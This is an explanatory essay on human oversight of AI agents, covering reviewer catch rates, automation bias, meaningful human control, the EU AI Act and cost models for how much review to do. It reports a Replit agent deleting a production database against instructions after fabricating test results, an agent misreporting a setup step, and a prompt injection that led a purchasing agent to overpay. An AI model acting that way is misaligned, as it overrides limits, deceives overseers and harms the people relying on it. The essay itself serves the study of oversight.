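The independent experiment *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 programmers on finished work, giving each of them six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning the code broke a requirement but still passed the checks. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

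The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed, though some of the extra time may have gone to fixing the defects. Advanced programmers did better than beginners, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than those with less.

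Feedback may have helped the programmers resolve silent defects. The share they resolved rose from 28% to 51% after they saw their results from the first three tasks, although their confidence was no better a guide than before. A visible failure seems to have had a short-lived effect. Programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

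The 39% and Anthropic's 13.6% come from different tasks, so they don't conflict. These programmers had a written list of requirements to compare with finished code, whereas Anthropic's testers came across a single bad prompt in the middle of other work. The way an agent presents its work can also affect whether people catch its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked a computer-using agent by reading a long log of its steps missed small errors with large effects.

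Both experiments are artificial, as is most of this research. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled studies of oversight for mostly using invented checking tasks and indirect measures. A company can partly avoid this problem by planting errors in its own workflow while staff do their usual jobs.

### Automation bias

The difficulty is much older than coding agents. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they need to step in when the automation fails. They get less practice as the automation improves. Endsley and Kiris found a related effect in their navigation experiment, where people lost track of the situation.

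Approving an agent's actions is also harder than it looks. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an approver must judge each decision as an expert in the task would, keep track of the agent's plan and earlier actions, and anticipate side effects. Someone who can't do all this within a few seconds must either stop working or trust the agent.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people act on a system's wrong advice and overlook problems it fails to flag, and the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

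*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise protected them only partly. The AI product was fictitious and the researchers chose its error rate, so the figures measure how people respond to advice they trust, not how often a hospital would make such mistakes.

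Other studies report far smaller numbers, partly because they count differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. This share is low partly because the 560 include all the cases in which the advice was right, where this mistake was impossible. Correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgement in 29 cases, so more judgements changed for the worse than for the better.

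Advice can improve people's average performance while making them worse at catching its errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 92% of the time if the model cited no source, but only 35% of the time if it cited one. The citations seem to have led physicians to think they didn't need to check the answer, even though citations are supposed to help people check. They also made physicians quicker to accept advice that was right.

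### When people and AI work together

If people catch few errors, a person working with an AI could do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, nearly all from before generative AI was in common use. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, so that results measured on different scales could be compared.

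Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One of the pooled studies used the same design on different tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

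AI has improved a great deal since those experiments, but a follow-up found the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for, read and code the literature on generative AI, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, and the human audits of the agents' work were small.

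These averages don't translate directly into catch rates. They combine losses as different as a slightly worse essay and a missed tumour, and results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Also, in over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, so they could replace a right answer with a wrong one. A reviewer who can only add refusals, as in the calculation that gave 943, can't lower the catch rate but can still block harmless actions.

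The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, since experiments that split the work may differ from the others in other ways. Still, it is some evidence for giving employees the refund claims they judge well and leaving the rest to the agent, rather than having employees review everything the agent does.

### Meaningful human control

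A catch rate covers only the errors a tester can identify in advance. People also want someone to be able to answer for what a system does, which is the purpose of meaningful human control. The idea comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave it two conditions, tracking and tracing. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) explains both.

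Tracking means that the system's behaviour changes when the relevant human reasons change, much as the mercury in a thermometer moves with the temperature and not with the humidity. Tracing means that at least one of the system's designers or users properly understands what it can do, what effects it may have and why those effects matter morally.

The Australian welfare system failed on both counts. The program cancelled payments regardless of the circumstances that the law now required officials to consider, and neither the policy staff nor the lawyers understood the whole process.

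Tracking is the easier of the two to test. A tester can submit pairs of cases that differ in one fact. The outcome should change if that fact is a good reason to decide differently and stay the same if it is irrelevant. However, someone has to say beforehand which reasons are relevant, and people may disagree.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned the two conditions into four properties that engineers can design for:

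- The system has explicit limits on where it can work and where it morally ought to, and the AI stays within them.
- People and the AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. A car is dangerous if the driver thinks the car is in charge while the car's software is leaving control to the driver.
- The people responsible have the ability and authority to control the system.
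- Every action of the AI can lead an investigator back to human decisions, made by people who knew that they were responsible for them.

For the third property, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from Flemisch and colleagues: a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. A driver may have the right to take over from an automated car, but that right is of little use if the car gives the warning at the last second. A manager's authority over hiring is likewise of little use if they sign off an AI's recommendations without examining any candidate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that people who have authority without ability become scapegoats.

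Catch-rate tests can measure that ability. Anthropic's testers had full authority to refuse the dangerous command, but 86.4% of them approved it. Even if they were able to read the command, when nearly everyone is careless in the same way, and more careless with every prompt, the arrangement is a better explanation than the individuals. An employer who held each tester fully responsible would be breaking the rule.

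### Measuring felt control and actual results

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tried to measure meaningful human control directly. They divided it into subjective control (whether people feel in control), normative control (whether the decisions follow official guidelines) and moral control (whether the decisions follow the person's own values).

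Their 21 participants, none with a medical background, played a doctor in a simulated pandemic. They had to send each of 16 patients to intensive care, to a ward or home, with only three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. Each participant first did this alone, then worked with an AI agent in three ways, in random order:

- The agent gave information and advice, and the participant decided.
- The participant and the agent divided the patients between them.
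- The agent decided about every patient, following instructions based on the guidelines and on values that the participant had stated earlier.

For subjective control, participants rated how much control they had felt and how content they were with four of the decisions. Neither rating differed significantly between the conditions. Participants may have felt about as much in control when the agent decided everything as when they did, or there may have been too few of them to detect a difference. The paper nevertheless concludes that its subjective measures were sensitive enough, because participants found the autonomous agent less believable and felt less moral strain when it decided.

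To measure normative control, an ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience judged in advance which decisions about each patient would follow the guidelines. Overall, 54% of the decisions made followed them. The proportion was highest when participants and the agent divided the patients, and next highest when the agent advised. It was lower when the agent decided alone, and that result did not differ significantly from the result when participants worked without an agent.

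People working alone had complete control but followed the guidelines least, so compliance measures the quality of the decisions more than who controlled them. Van den Bosch and colleagues themselves call it a weak measure. The nurse judged each patient without knowing how many beds were free, so participants lost marks if they broke a guideline to save a bed for a sicker patient. Because everyone worked alone first, practice may also explain part of the later improvement.

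The measure of moral control failed. Beforehand, participants said whether a patient's age, sex, marital status or profession should affect the decision, and in which direction. The researchers then scored each decision from −1 (against those values) to +1 (in line with them). The averages were close to zero in every condition. Even the autonomous agent, which was programmed with the participant's stated values, scored −0.14. If the measure can't detect values that were programmed in, it probably can't detect them in people's decisions either. The researchers attributed the failure to their direct questions, which gave participants little reason to reflect.

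The experiment is too small to show how hospitals should use AI, but it confirms that feeling in control is poor evidence of being in control. Similarly, the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were almost as confident about the defects they missed as about those they fixed. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish perceived oversight from behavioural oversight, such as running extra tests, and from effective oversight, which means that the person dealt with the defect. A survey of reviewers can measure only perceived oversight.

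### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, and the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets overseers, as far as is appropriate, understand its limits, monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

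According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these high-risk rules will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include education and asylum, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law firm Cooley says an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective human oversight but sets no catch rate or other figure for judging whether it is effective. Its requirement on automation bias is weaker still. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the provider only has to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, although the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system, where workload and working habits contribute to it. Another article requires that organisation to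 appoint competent overseers.

Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer relied too much on a system usually requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Planted errors solve this problem in cases a tester can construct, because the tester knows the answer, but not in decisions such as asylum claims, where experts may disagree about the right outcome. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act should refer to the latest research on automation bias. The standards could go further and require providers or users to report the results of planted-error tests wherever a right answer exists.

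### Someone to answer for the outcome

The refund shop might want to keep its employees even if they hardly ever stopped a bad payment that the automated check had missed, so that a person answers for each refund. Van den Bosch and colleagues give two reasons why organisations assign this responsibility to people. Guidelines contain imprecise terms, such as "proportionate" when a treatment must be proportionate to its risks, and people are thought to be better at applying them in context. People, unlike programs, also have legal personhood, so others can hold them to account.

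Neither reason justifies having an employee approve 400 refunds a day without time to judge any of them. The employee would be officially responsible for payments they couldn't really control, which is what Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mean by a scapegoat. The shop could instead give responsibility to a manager who sets the payment limits, chooses the check, sees how many planted frauds it misses and can switch it off. That manager couldn't have stopped a particular bad refund, but could fairly be held responsible for deciding to accept a known rate of them.

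The TNO participants felt less moral strain when the agent decided for them, even though it followed instructions based on their own values. A manager who is responsible for refusals but never sees a refused customer may also come to feel less strain, so it would help if the manager examined some individual cases too.

In other settings the person affected has a claim to individual consideration, which a manager can't provide. The Australian Parliament asked officials to judge whether each cancellation was right. An official who considered every case and still cancelled nearly every payment would rarely change an outcome, and so might seem unnecessary under a catch-rate test. But that official would be doing what the law required, unlike one who confirmed each cancellation within four seconds. To tell them apart, an auditor would need to check how long officials spend on a case, which facts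 they see, and whether their decisions change when the facts do.

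## Calculating the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost

Having an official review every cancellation costs money, even when the review doesn't change the outcome. Where the law doesn't require this review, an organisation can ask whether it is worth the cost. This is easiest to judge for a single action.

### When a review pays for itself

Let h be the expected harm of an unreviewed action, c the cost of a review and q the reviewer's catch rate. On average, a review prevents q × h of harm, so it is worth doing when q × h is greater than c. The break-even harm is therefore c / q.

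Suppose an employee of the online shop spends a minute reviewing each refund, at a cost of $0.50. If the employee caught every harmful refund, review would be worth paying for when the expected harm per refund exceeded $0.50. If the employee caught only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, the expected harm would have to exceed about $3.68. At the automated check's catch rate of 89%, the threshold would be about $0.56. These thresholds are averages over all refunds, most of which are harmless. If one refund in a thousand were harmful, each harmful refund would have to cost about $3,680 on average for review at the testers' catch rate to break even.

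If the shop already runs an automated check, the calculation should use the amount the employee adds to the check's catch rate. Anthropic's testers added only 0.57 percentage points, so the break-even harm is about $88.

Reviewers also block harmless actions. If f is the share of actions they wrongly block and b is the cost of each wrong block, review lowers the expected cost when q × h is greater than c + f × b. Suppose employees wrongly refuse 1% of refunds, and each wrong refusal costs the shop $20 in complaints and delay. This adds $0.20 to the expected cost of each review.

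| Reviewer | Catch rate | Break-even harm | Break-even harm with wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything harmful | 100% | $0.50 | $0.70 |
| As good as the automated check | 89% | $0.56 | $0.79 |
| As good as Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | $3.68 | $5.15 |
| A tester added to the automated check | 0.57% | $88 | $123 |

The approach is older than AI agents. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, a paper in NASA's archive, uses the same inputs to choose between a person and a machine for detecting failures: how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, what those mistakes cost, and how common failures are.

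An agent can also apply the rule to itself if it can estimate how likely it is to be right. According to *Act or Escalate?* (2026), if a mistake costs w and a human review costs c, the agent minimises expected cost by acting alone only when its confidence is at least 1 − c/w. For a $10 mistake and a $0.50 review, this threshold is 95%. But the agent's confidence has to be accurate. An agent that is 95% confident but right only 91% of the time takes on an expected loss of $0.90 to avoid a $0.50 review.

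That threshold assumes that the person always gets the answer right. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the threshold falls to about 63%, so the calculation supports more autonomy when reviewers are worse. It only compares review with no review, though, and sometimes the agent shouldn't take the action at all. Suppose a certain kind of refund earns the shop $2 in goodwill and carries $3 of expected harm. Inattentive review would prevent only $0.41 of the harm, which is less than the $0.50 it costs. Without review, the shop loses $1 on each refund, so it should stop the agent from making them.

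### Choosing the share of actions to review

Under the rule, we would review either all of a thousand identical actions or none of them, but the rule does not account for how errors spread. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a purchasing agent that can place orders of up to 50,000 rupees by itself. A vendor's web page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows the instruction and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have placed one.

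Their model lets a be the share of actions that nobody reviews. The expected cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The first term is the cost of reviewing the remaining actions, and the second is the harm from the unreviewed ones. β (beta) measures how much errors spread between unreviewed actions. The expected harm of each unreviewed action rises from h when people review nearly everything to h(1 + β) when they review nothing. If β is 1.5, for example, it rises from h to 2.5h.

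Raising a slightly saves review costs at the rate c and adds harm at the rate h + 2βha. The cheapest share is where the two are equal:

a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

If h is at least as large as c, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and the shop should review everything. If h is at most c/(1 + 2β), the formula gives 1 or more, and the shop should review nothing. If a review costs $0.50 and β = 1.5, the shop should review everything when h is $0.50 or more, nothing when h is $0.125 or less, and some actions when h is between those values. If errors don't spread, β is zero and the middle range disappears.

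Darapaneni and colleagues give an example with β = 1.5 in which harm is "a third" of the review cost and a* is 0.78, so people review about a fifth of the actions. But a* is 0.78 when the ratio of harm to review cost is 0.3, and 0.67 when it is exactly a third. Rounding the ratio therefore changes the share of actions to review from 22% to 33%.

Near the optimum, this sensitivity has little effect on the total cost. With a $0.50 review and h = $0.15, the optimal policy costs 36.4 cents per action and reviewing nothing costs 37.5 cents. Misjudging the harm is much more expensive. If h is actually $0.45, leaving 78% of actions unreviewed costs 87 cents per action, compared with 50 cents for the best policy. The opposite mistake, treating a harm of $0.15 as $0.45, adds only 12 cents per action. In this example, a shop that is unsure about the harm should review too much rather than too little.

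The model also assumes that reviewers catch every error. Suppose they catch only 13.6%, and the errors they miss spread just like those in unreviewed actions. If the other numbers stay the same, the shop should then review nothing until h reaches about $0.92, and everything once it reaches about $1.02. Reviewing only some of the actions makes sense only in the narrow range between those values.

The catch rate also depends on how much people have to review. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over a session, which would have raised the break-even harm for a $0.50 review from $2.94 to $10. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that sends a reviewer five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five. In its model of tired reviewers, safety is highest when the guard sends the reviewer only some of the actions. This result does not come from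 observing real reviewers.

To limit the total budget, Darapaneni and colleagues borrow a result from information security. Gordon and Loeb showed that, under broad assumptions, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss on preventing it. Their result relies on diminishing returns, where each extra dollar of protection achieves less than the last. But in T(a) with β = 0, the thousandth review prevents as much harm as the first, so it can be worth spending almost the whole expected loss on reviews. Before relying on the 37% limit, a shop would need to know whether its later reviews catch less than its earlier ones.

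### Separating failure from harm

The single number h combines how often the system fails, how often a failure does damage and how bad the damage is. An organisation can change these separately, by improving the model, adding checks or limiting the size of a payment. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, therefore split the expected loss per decision into three factors:

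E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm at automation level A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of that harm. If carrying out a bad output always does harm, P(H | F, A) is the probability that nobody stops the output. Where review is the only safeguard, this probability is one minus the catch rate, which a company can estimate by planting errors and counting how many reviewers catch.

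The total cost adds the cost of running the system and the cost of oversight. At the cheapest automation level A*,

dC_auto/dA + dC_oversight/dA + P(F) × E[S | H] × dP(H | F, A)/dA = 0

The organisation should keep raising automation until the expected harm added by a further small increase would equal the savings in running and oversight costs. The best level is lower when failures are more common or more severe, when automation lets more of them through, or when oversight is cheap.

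The condition requires small changes in A to be meaningful, and A doesn't fully meet that requirement. Srivastava and Sah set A to the highest of three scores, which measure decision authority, how hard the system is to override and how slowly failures are detected. Decision authority can only be 0 (a person decides), 0.5 (a person approves) or 1 (the system decides). A company with three possible arrangements can calculate the total cost of each and choose the lowest, without using calculus.

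In their example, a lender handles 1,000 credit applications a month, its system fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With high automation, 85% of failures cause harm, so the expected loss is $1,275 per application. With human review, 15% of failures cause harm, and the expected loss falls to $225. Review costs $100,000 a month and prevents an expected $1.05 million in monthly losses, for a net gain of $950,000 a month.

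These numbers are invented, and planted-error tests suggest that reviewers would stop fewer than 85% of failures. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the 85% figure. In the rule for one action, h is $1,275 and c is $100, so review saves more than it costs at any catch rate above about 8%. Review would therefore be worthwhile even if the reviewers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers.

Srivastava and Sah also apply the formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. They divide the loss by an assumed maximum of $500 million and by 0.9 for high automation, and conclude that the probability of failure was about 0.98. This treats one actual loss as an average over many possible outcomes. We can't tell from one disaster whether such an update fails nearly every time or once in a hundred times. Their estimate that more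 oversight would have cut the expected loss by 83% therefore has little support.

The formula also assumes that the failure rate stays the same when the level of automation changes. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that Knight's automation may have discouraged careful testing. Another company could instead test a system more carefully because nobody will be checking its work.

### Taking back control after an error

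In the models so far, the level of autonomy is fixed. But a person supervising an agent learns something whenever it makes a mistake. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. It had already fabricated data and test results, which could have prompted someone to take over.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model this with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of more events. In simplified form, the rate of incidents at time t is

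λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate, the tᵢ are the times of past incidents, and φ is the extra risk from each incident, which fades with time. This gives people a reason to take control after a cluster of incidents and to return it to the agent after a quiet period.

The researchers used two sets of records to test whether past incidents help predict new ones. The first came from AgentLogs, a collection of coding-agent sessions on GitHub. They labelled the errors in 163 sessions and tested predictions on 78 held-out sessions, which contained 52 incidents. In one session, the agent tried to open a script at the wrong path, although its search had found the right one. It later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had read the file containing that step.

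The second set, ODCV-Bench, contains 950 runs in which agents faced conflicting goals and constraints, with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions. In both sets, a model that used the history of incidents predicted better than one that used only the context. Its log likelihood (a score for how much probability a model assigned to what happened) was higher by 10.0 for the timing of errors in AgentLogs (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6) and by 4.2 per 1,000 decisions for ODCV-Bench (interval 1.9 to 7.0).

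The evidence is preliminary because the labels are provisional and the researchers tried other specifications before the final test. Errors might also cluster because some sessions are harder than others, even though the models adjust for some differences in context. If difficulty is the cause, an early error is still a useful warning of later ones, but correcting it won't prevent them.

Yan and colleagues tested the switching only in simulation. They trained a program to decide how closely a person should check the work and how urgently to transfer control, with a penalty for each transfer. A score combined project quality with penalties for risk, supervision and switching, and higher scores (closer to zero) were better.

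| Policy | AI in control at the start | Person in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Switching, with memory of when incidents happened | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Switching, without that memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI always in control | −98.1 | |
| Person always in control | | −96.0 |

Switching with memory did better than leaving either the AI or the person in control throughout. Without that memory, a simulated project that began under human control did worse than if the person had kept control, so badly timed switching can be worse than not switching.

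The best amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. With the AI in control at the start, people held control 46.4% of the time in the standard simulation. This fell to 0.9% when incidents triggered others half as strongly, and rose to 73.6% when they triggered others 1.5 times as strongly. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its standard value cut people's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. A higher cost of switching tended to leave control with whoever had it first.

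The simulation also assumes that supervisors notice incidents immediately and that their checking makes further incidents less likely. The program sets how quickly a transfer is likely to happen, but not exactly when, so it can't replace an emergency stop.

### Where to use scarce reviewers

A company with few reviewers also has to decide which work they should check. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) considers a chain of AI systems, such as one that writes code, one that evaluates it and several that test it. The paper recommends putting review at the step where it most improves the final result, which isn't necessarily the weakest step. It is often an early one, because a correction there protects every later step.

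Under his formula, a company should mainly review tasks the agent gets right about 75% of the time. Reviewers find few errors when the agent is nearly always right, and they end up redoing the work when it is usually wrong, in which case the company needs a better agent. But the formula omits the severity of errors. An agent that is right 99% of the time when sending large payments may need review more than one that is right 75% of the time when drafting replies. A simple correction is to divide the harm a review prevents, q × h, by the time the review takes, and rank tasks by the result.

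*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does recommend considering consequences first. It recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and having people review actions that are high-impact, irreversible or unfamiliar, or that the agent has little confidence in. It also suggests reserving some ordinary decisions for people so that they keep their skills, a benefit that none of these cost formulas includes.

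Azevedo also calculates the least review that can meet a quality target. If an agent is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of its errors, they have to review at least 85% of its work for 80% of it to be correct. If they caught only 13.6% of errors, just 61% of the work would be correct even if they reviewed everything. That misses the target, so the company shouldn't delegate the task to that agent.

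Good review can hide how weak an agent is. In a software workflow that Azevedo partly reconstructed, one stage was right 62% of the time before correction and 90% after it. A manager who saw only the second figure might remove the review that produced it, so Azevedo recommends recording both figures. He tested the theory mainly in simulations built on its own assumptions, so the results show that the mathematics is consistent but not that the theory works in a real company.

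### Estimating the trade-off from records

Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has measured the inputs to their formula in a real deployment. They suggest a company begin by recording an agent's actions for a week, noting which ones people reviewed and which caused harm.

Existing business records can supply part of the answer. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) used 251,734 purchasing cases from a multinational company to build and test a simple agent. The agent took whichever step staff had most often taken in the same situation, but passed the decision to a person when the situation was rare, the amount was high or staff had acted too inconsistently. They tested it on the most recent fifth of the cases, using three different limits for inconsistency.

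| Human decisions per case | Cases completed without a wrong step by the agent |
|---|---|
| 1.90 | 45.2% |
| 2.26 | 49.6% |
| 3.02 | 55.6% |

A company can use these figures to calculate how many extra human decisions it takes to prevent one failure. Over 100 cases, going from 1.90 to 2.26 human decisions per case takes 36 more decisions and prevents 4.4 failures, or about 8 decisions per failure prevented. Going from 2.26 to 3.02 takes about 13 decisions per failure prevented. The company should make the second increase only if a failed case costs it more than about 13 human decisions cost.

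However, Pal and Bhattacharya counted every human decision as right and any step that differed from what staff had done as wrong, even if it was harmless or better. So the records measure how often the agent would depart from past practice, not how much harm it would do.

According to Srivastava and Sah, most collections of AI incidents don't record how automated the system was when it failed. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, does classify who stood between the system's action and the people it harmed, from a person using the system as a tool to nobody. But a count of incidents isn't enough to calculate a failure rate. If unreviewed systems caused twice as many incidents as reviewed ones, they might be more dangerous, or they might just have taken twice as many actions.

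### Rare disasters

Even a good record of ordinary use can give the wrong answer if most of the expected harm comes from rare events. Suppose one refund in a thousand costs the shop $100, and one in a million exposes its customer database and costs $5 million. The common error adds $0.10 to h and the rare one adds $5, for a total of $5.10. If the shop examined 100,000 past refunds, it would have about a 90% chance of finding no database leak. It would then estimate h at about $0.10 and conclude that a $0.50 review wasn't worth the money even if it caught every error. At the true value of h, the review would be worth its cost even with a catch rate of 10%.

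Showing statistically that such failures are rare enough takes far more data than most companies have. An average can also be misleading when a single loss could be impossible to recover from. Knight Capital lost nearly all its capital in 45 minutes, and a firm in that position can't make up the loss on later trades. Yan and colleagues include a penalty for unstable results, but somebody has to choose its size, which depends on how much risk people will accept.

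### Who pays and who decides

The formulas add up costs as if one person bore them all, but an employee may do the checking while the employer bears the loss. Suppose a $0.50 review would prevent $4.45 of expected harm, but only a tenth of that harm would affect the employee, through a lost bonus or a reprimand. The employee would then spend $0.50 on checking to save themselves about $0.45. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about programmers, for whom skimming is rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote.

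*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models employees who choose how much work to give to an AI and how carefully to check it. In the model, one employee may check the AI's work while another, only slightly worse at checking, accepts it unread. A better AI can leave the employer worse off, because it gives some employees less reason to check. The model doesn't assume that anyone is careless or biased. An employer who calculates the ideal amount of review therefore also has to give reviewers a reason to do it.

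People outside the organisation may also bear the losses. If the shop wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses money and the shop keeps it. If the shop calculates only its own costs, it will count that mistake as a gain, apart from any complaints. Including the customer's loss corrects this, but somebody has to decide whether to include it, and how much a given sum matters to a person with little money. The Australian payments raised the same difficulty.

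Even an organisation that sets its approval rules by habit weighs review against harm, without saying how. Some people would object to putting a price on such a loss at all, but Darapaneni and colleagues argue that every evaluation of this kind already contains weights, usually with all the weight on efficiency, and that an equation makes them visible.

An explicit model also shows which disagreements affect the decision. In the lending example, people who think reviewers catch 85% of failures and people who think they catch 20% should both choose review. But in the simulation of switching control, the answer depended on how strongly one error leads to another, so it is worth measuring that before debating the other assumptions.

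When a law requires a person to review every decision of a certain kind, a must be zero, whatever the formula recommends. We can still use the formula to calculate how much the rule costs. If a review costs $0.50, h = $0.15 and β = 1.5, reviewing everything costs about 14 cents more per decision than the cheapest policy. A legislator who believes that people are owed individual consideration can agree with this calculation and still accept the extra cost.

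## Finding out what risk the public accepts

The cheapest level of autonomy may still carry a risk that the people exposed to it would refuse. One proposal is therefore to first set a limit at the highest risk that society accepts, and let an AI system act without approval only while its risk stays within that limit. If R(a) is the risk at autonomy level a, and R* is the limit, the system may have any level at which R(a) is no greater than R*. This would apply Habli's definition of AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk.

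For the refund agent, risk rises as employees check less, so the rule gives a highest permissible level of autonomy. Cars may be different, because a driver who only supervises the software can lose track of the road, much as people lost track of the situation in Endsley and Kiris's experiment. Partial automation could then be more dangerous than either a human driver or a good self-driving car, and the rule would permit full autonomy but forbid the level just below it.

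To apply the rule, a regulator has to know how risky the system is and how much risk people accept. Measuring the system's risk takes a lot of evidence when failures are rare. The two classic ways to estimate how much risk people accept are to study the risks society already bears and to ask people.

### Acceptable risk in accident records

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* that society had reached acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and its social costs by trial, error and correction. If so, the number of deaths that society tolerates from cars or aircraft shows how much risk it accepts. A new technology with similar benefits is acceptable if it is no more dangerous. By this reasoning, self-driving cars would be acceptable once they were as safe as human drivers.

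The method depends on two assumptions, which *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes from Starr's paper. Accident records must show consistent patterns, and the preferences behind them must last long enough to predict future preferences. Starr compared deaths with benefits for several activities and found three patterns. People seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. The risk they accepted rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. They also seemed to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease.

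Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis with Starr's data and got different results. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit. The curve for involuntary activities depended on four points, and Starr had no benefit figure for one of them, natural hazards. With the other three points, risk rose with roughly the sixth power of the benefit. Two curves with different powers cross, so no single number like 1,000 can describe the gap between them.

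The benefit figures were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gives about $100. Under the third-power rule, this tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, as large as the supposed difference between voluntary and involuntary risks. Otway and Cohen concluded that the results were too sensitive to the assumptions. Starr had attached caveats to these patterns, but people who cited him often left them out.

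People can bear a risk without having judged it worthwhile, so a better dataset wouldn't solve the whole problem. Starr noted that more people travelled by car as driving became safer. But Otway and Cohen point out that car travel in the United States grew about sevenfold while real disposable income grew about fourfold, so many people may have started driving because they could afford to. For the same reason, the number of AI agents in use isn't proof that society accepts their risks.

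### Asking people

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon how much risk they would accept for each of 30 activities and technologies, from skiing to nuclear power. Asking people directly assumes that they have views about acceptable risk, can express them as numbers, and would stand by them when making a real decision.

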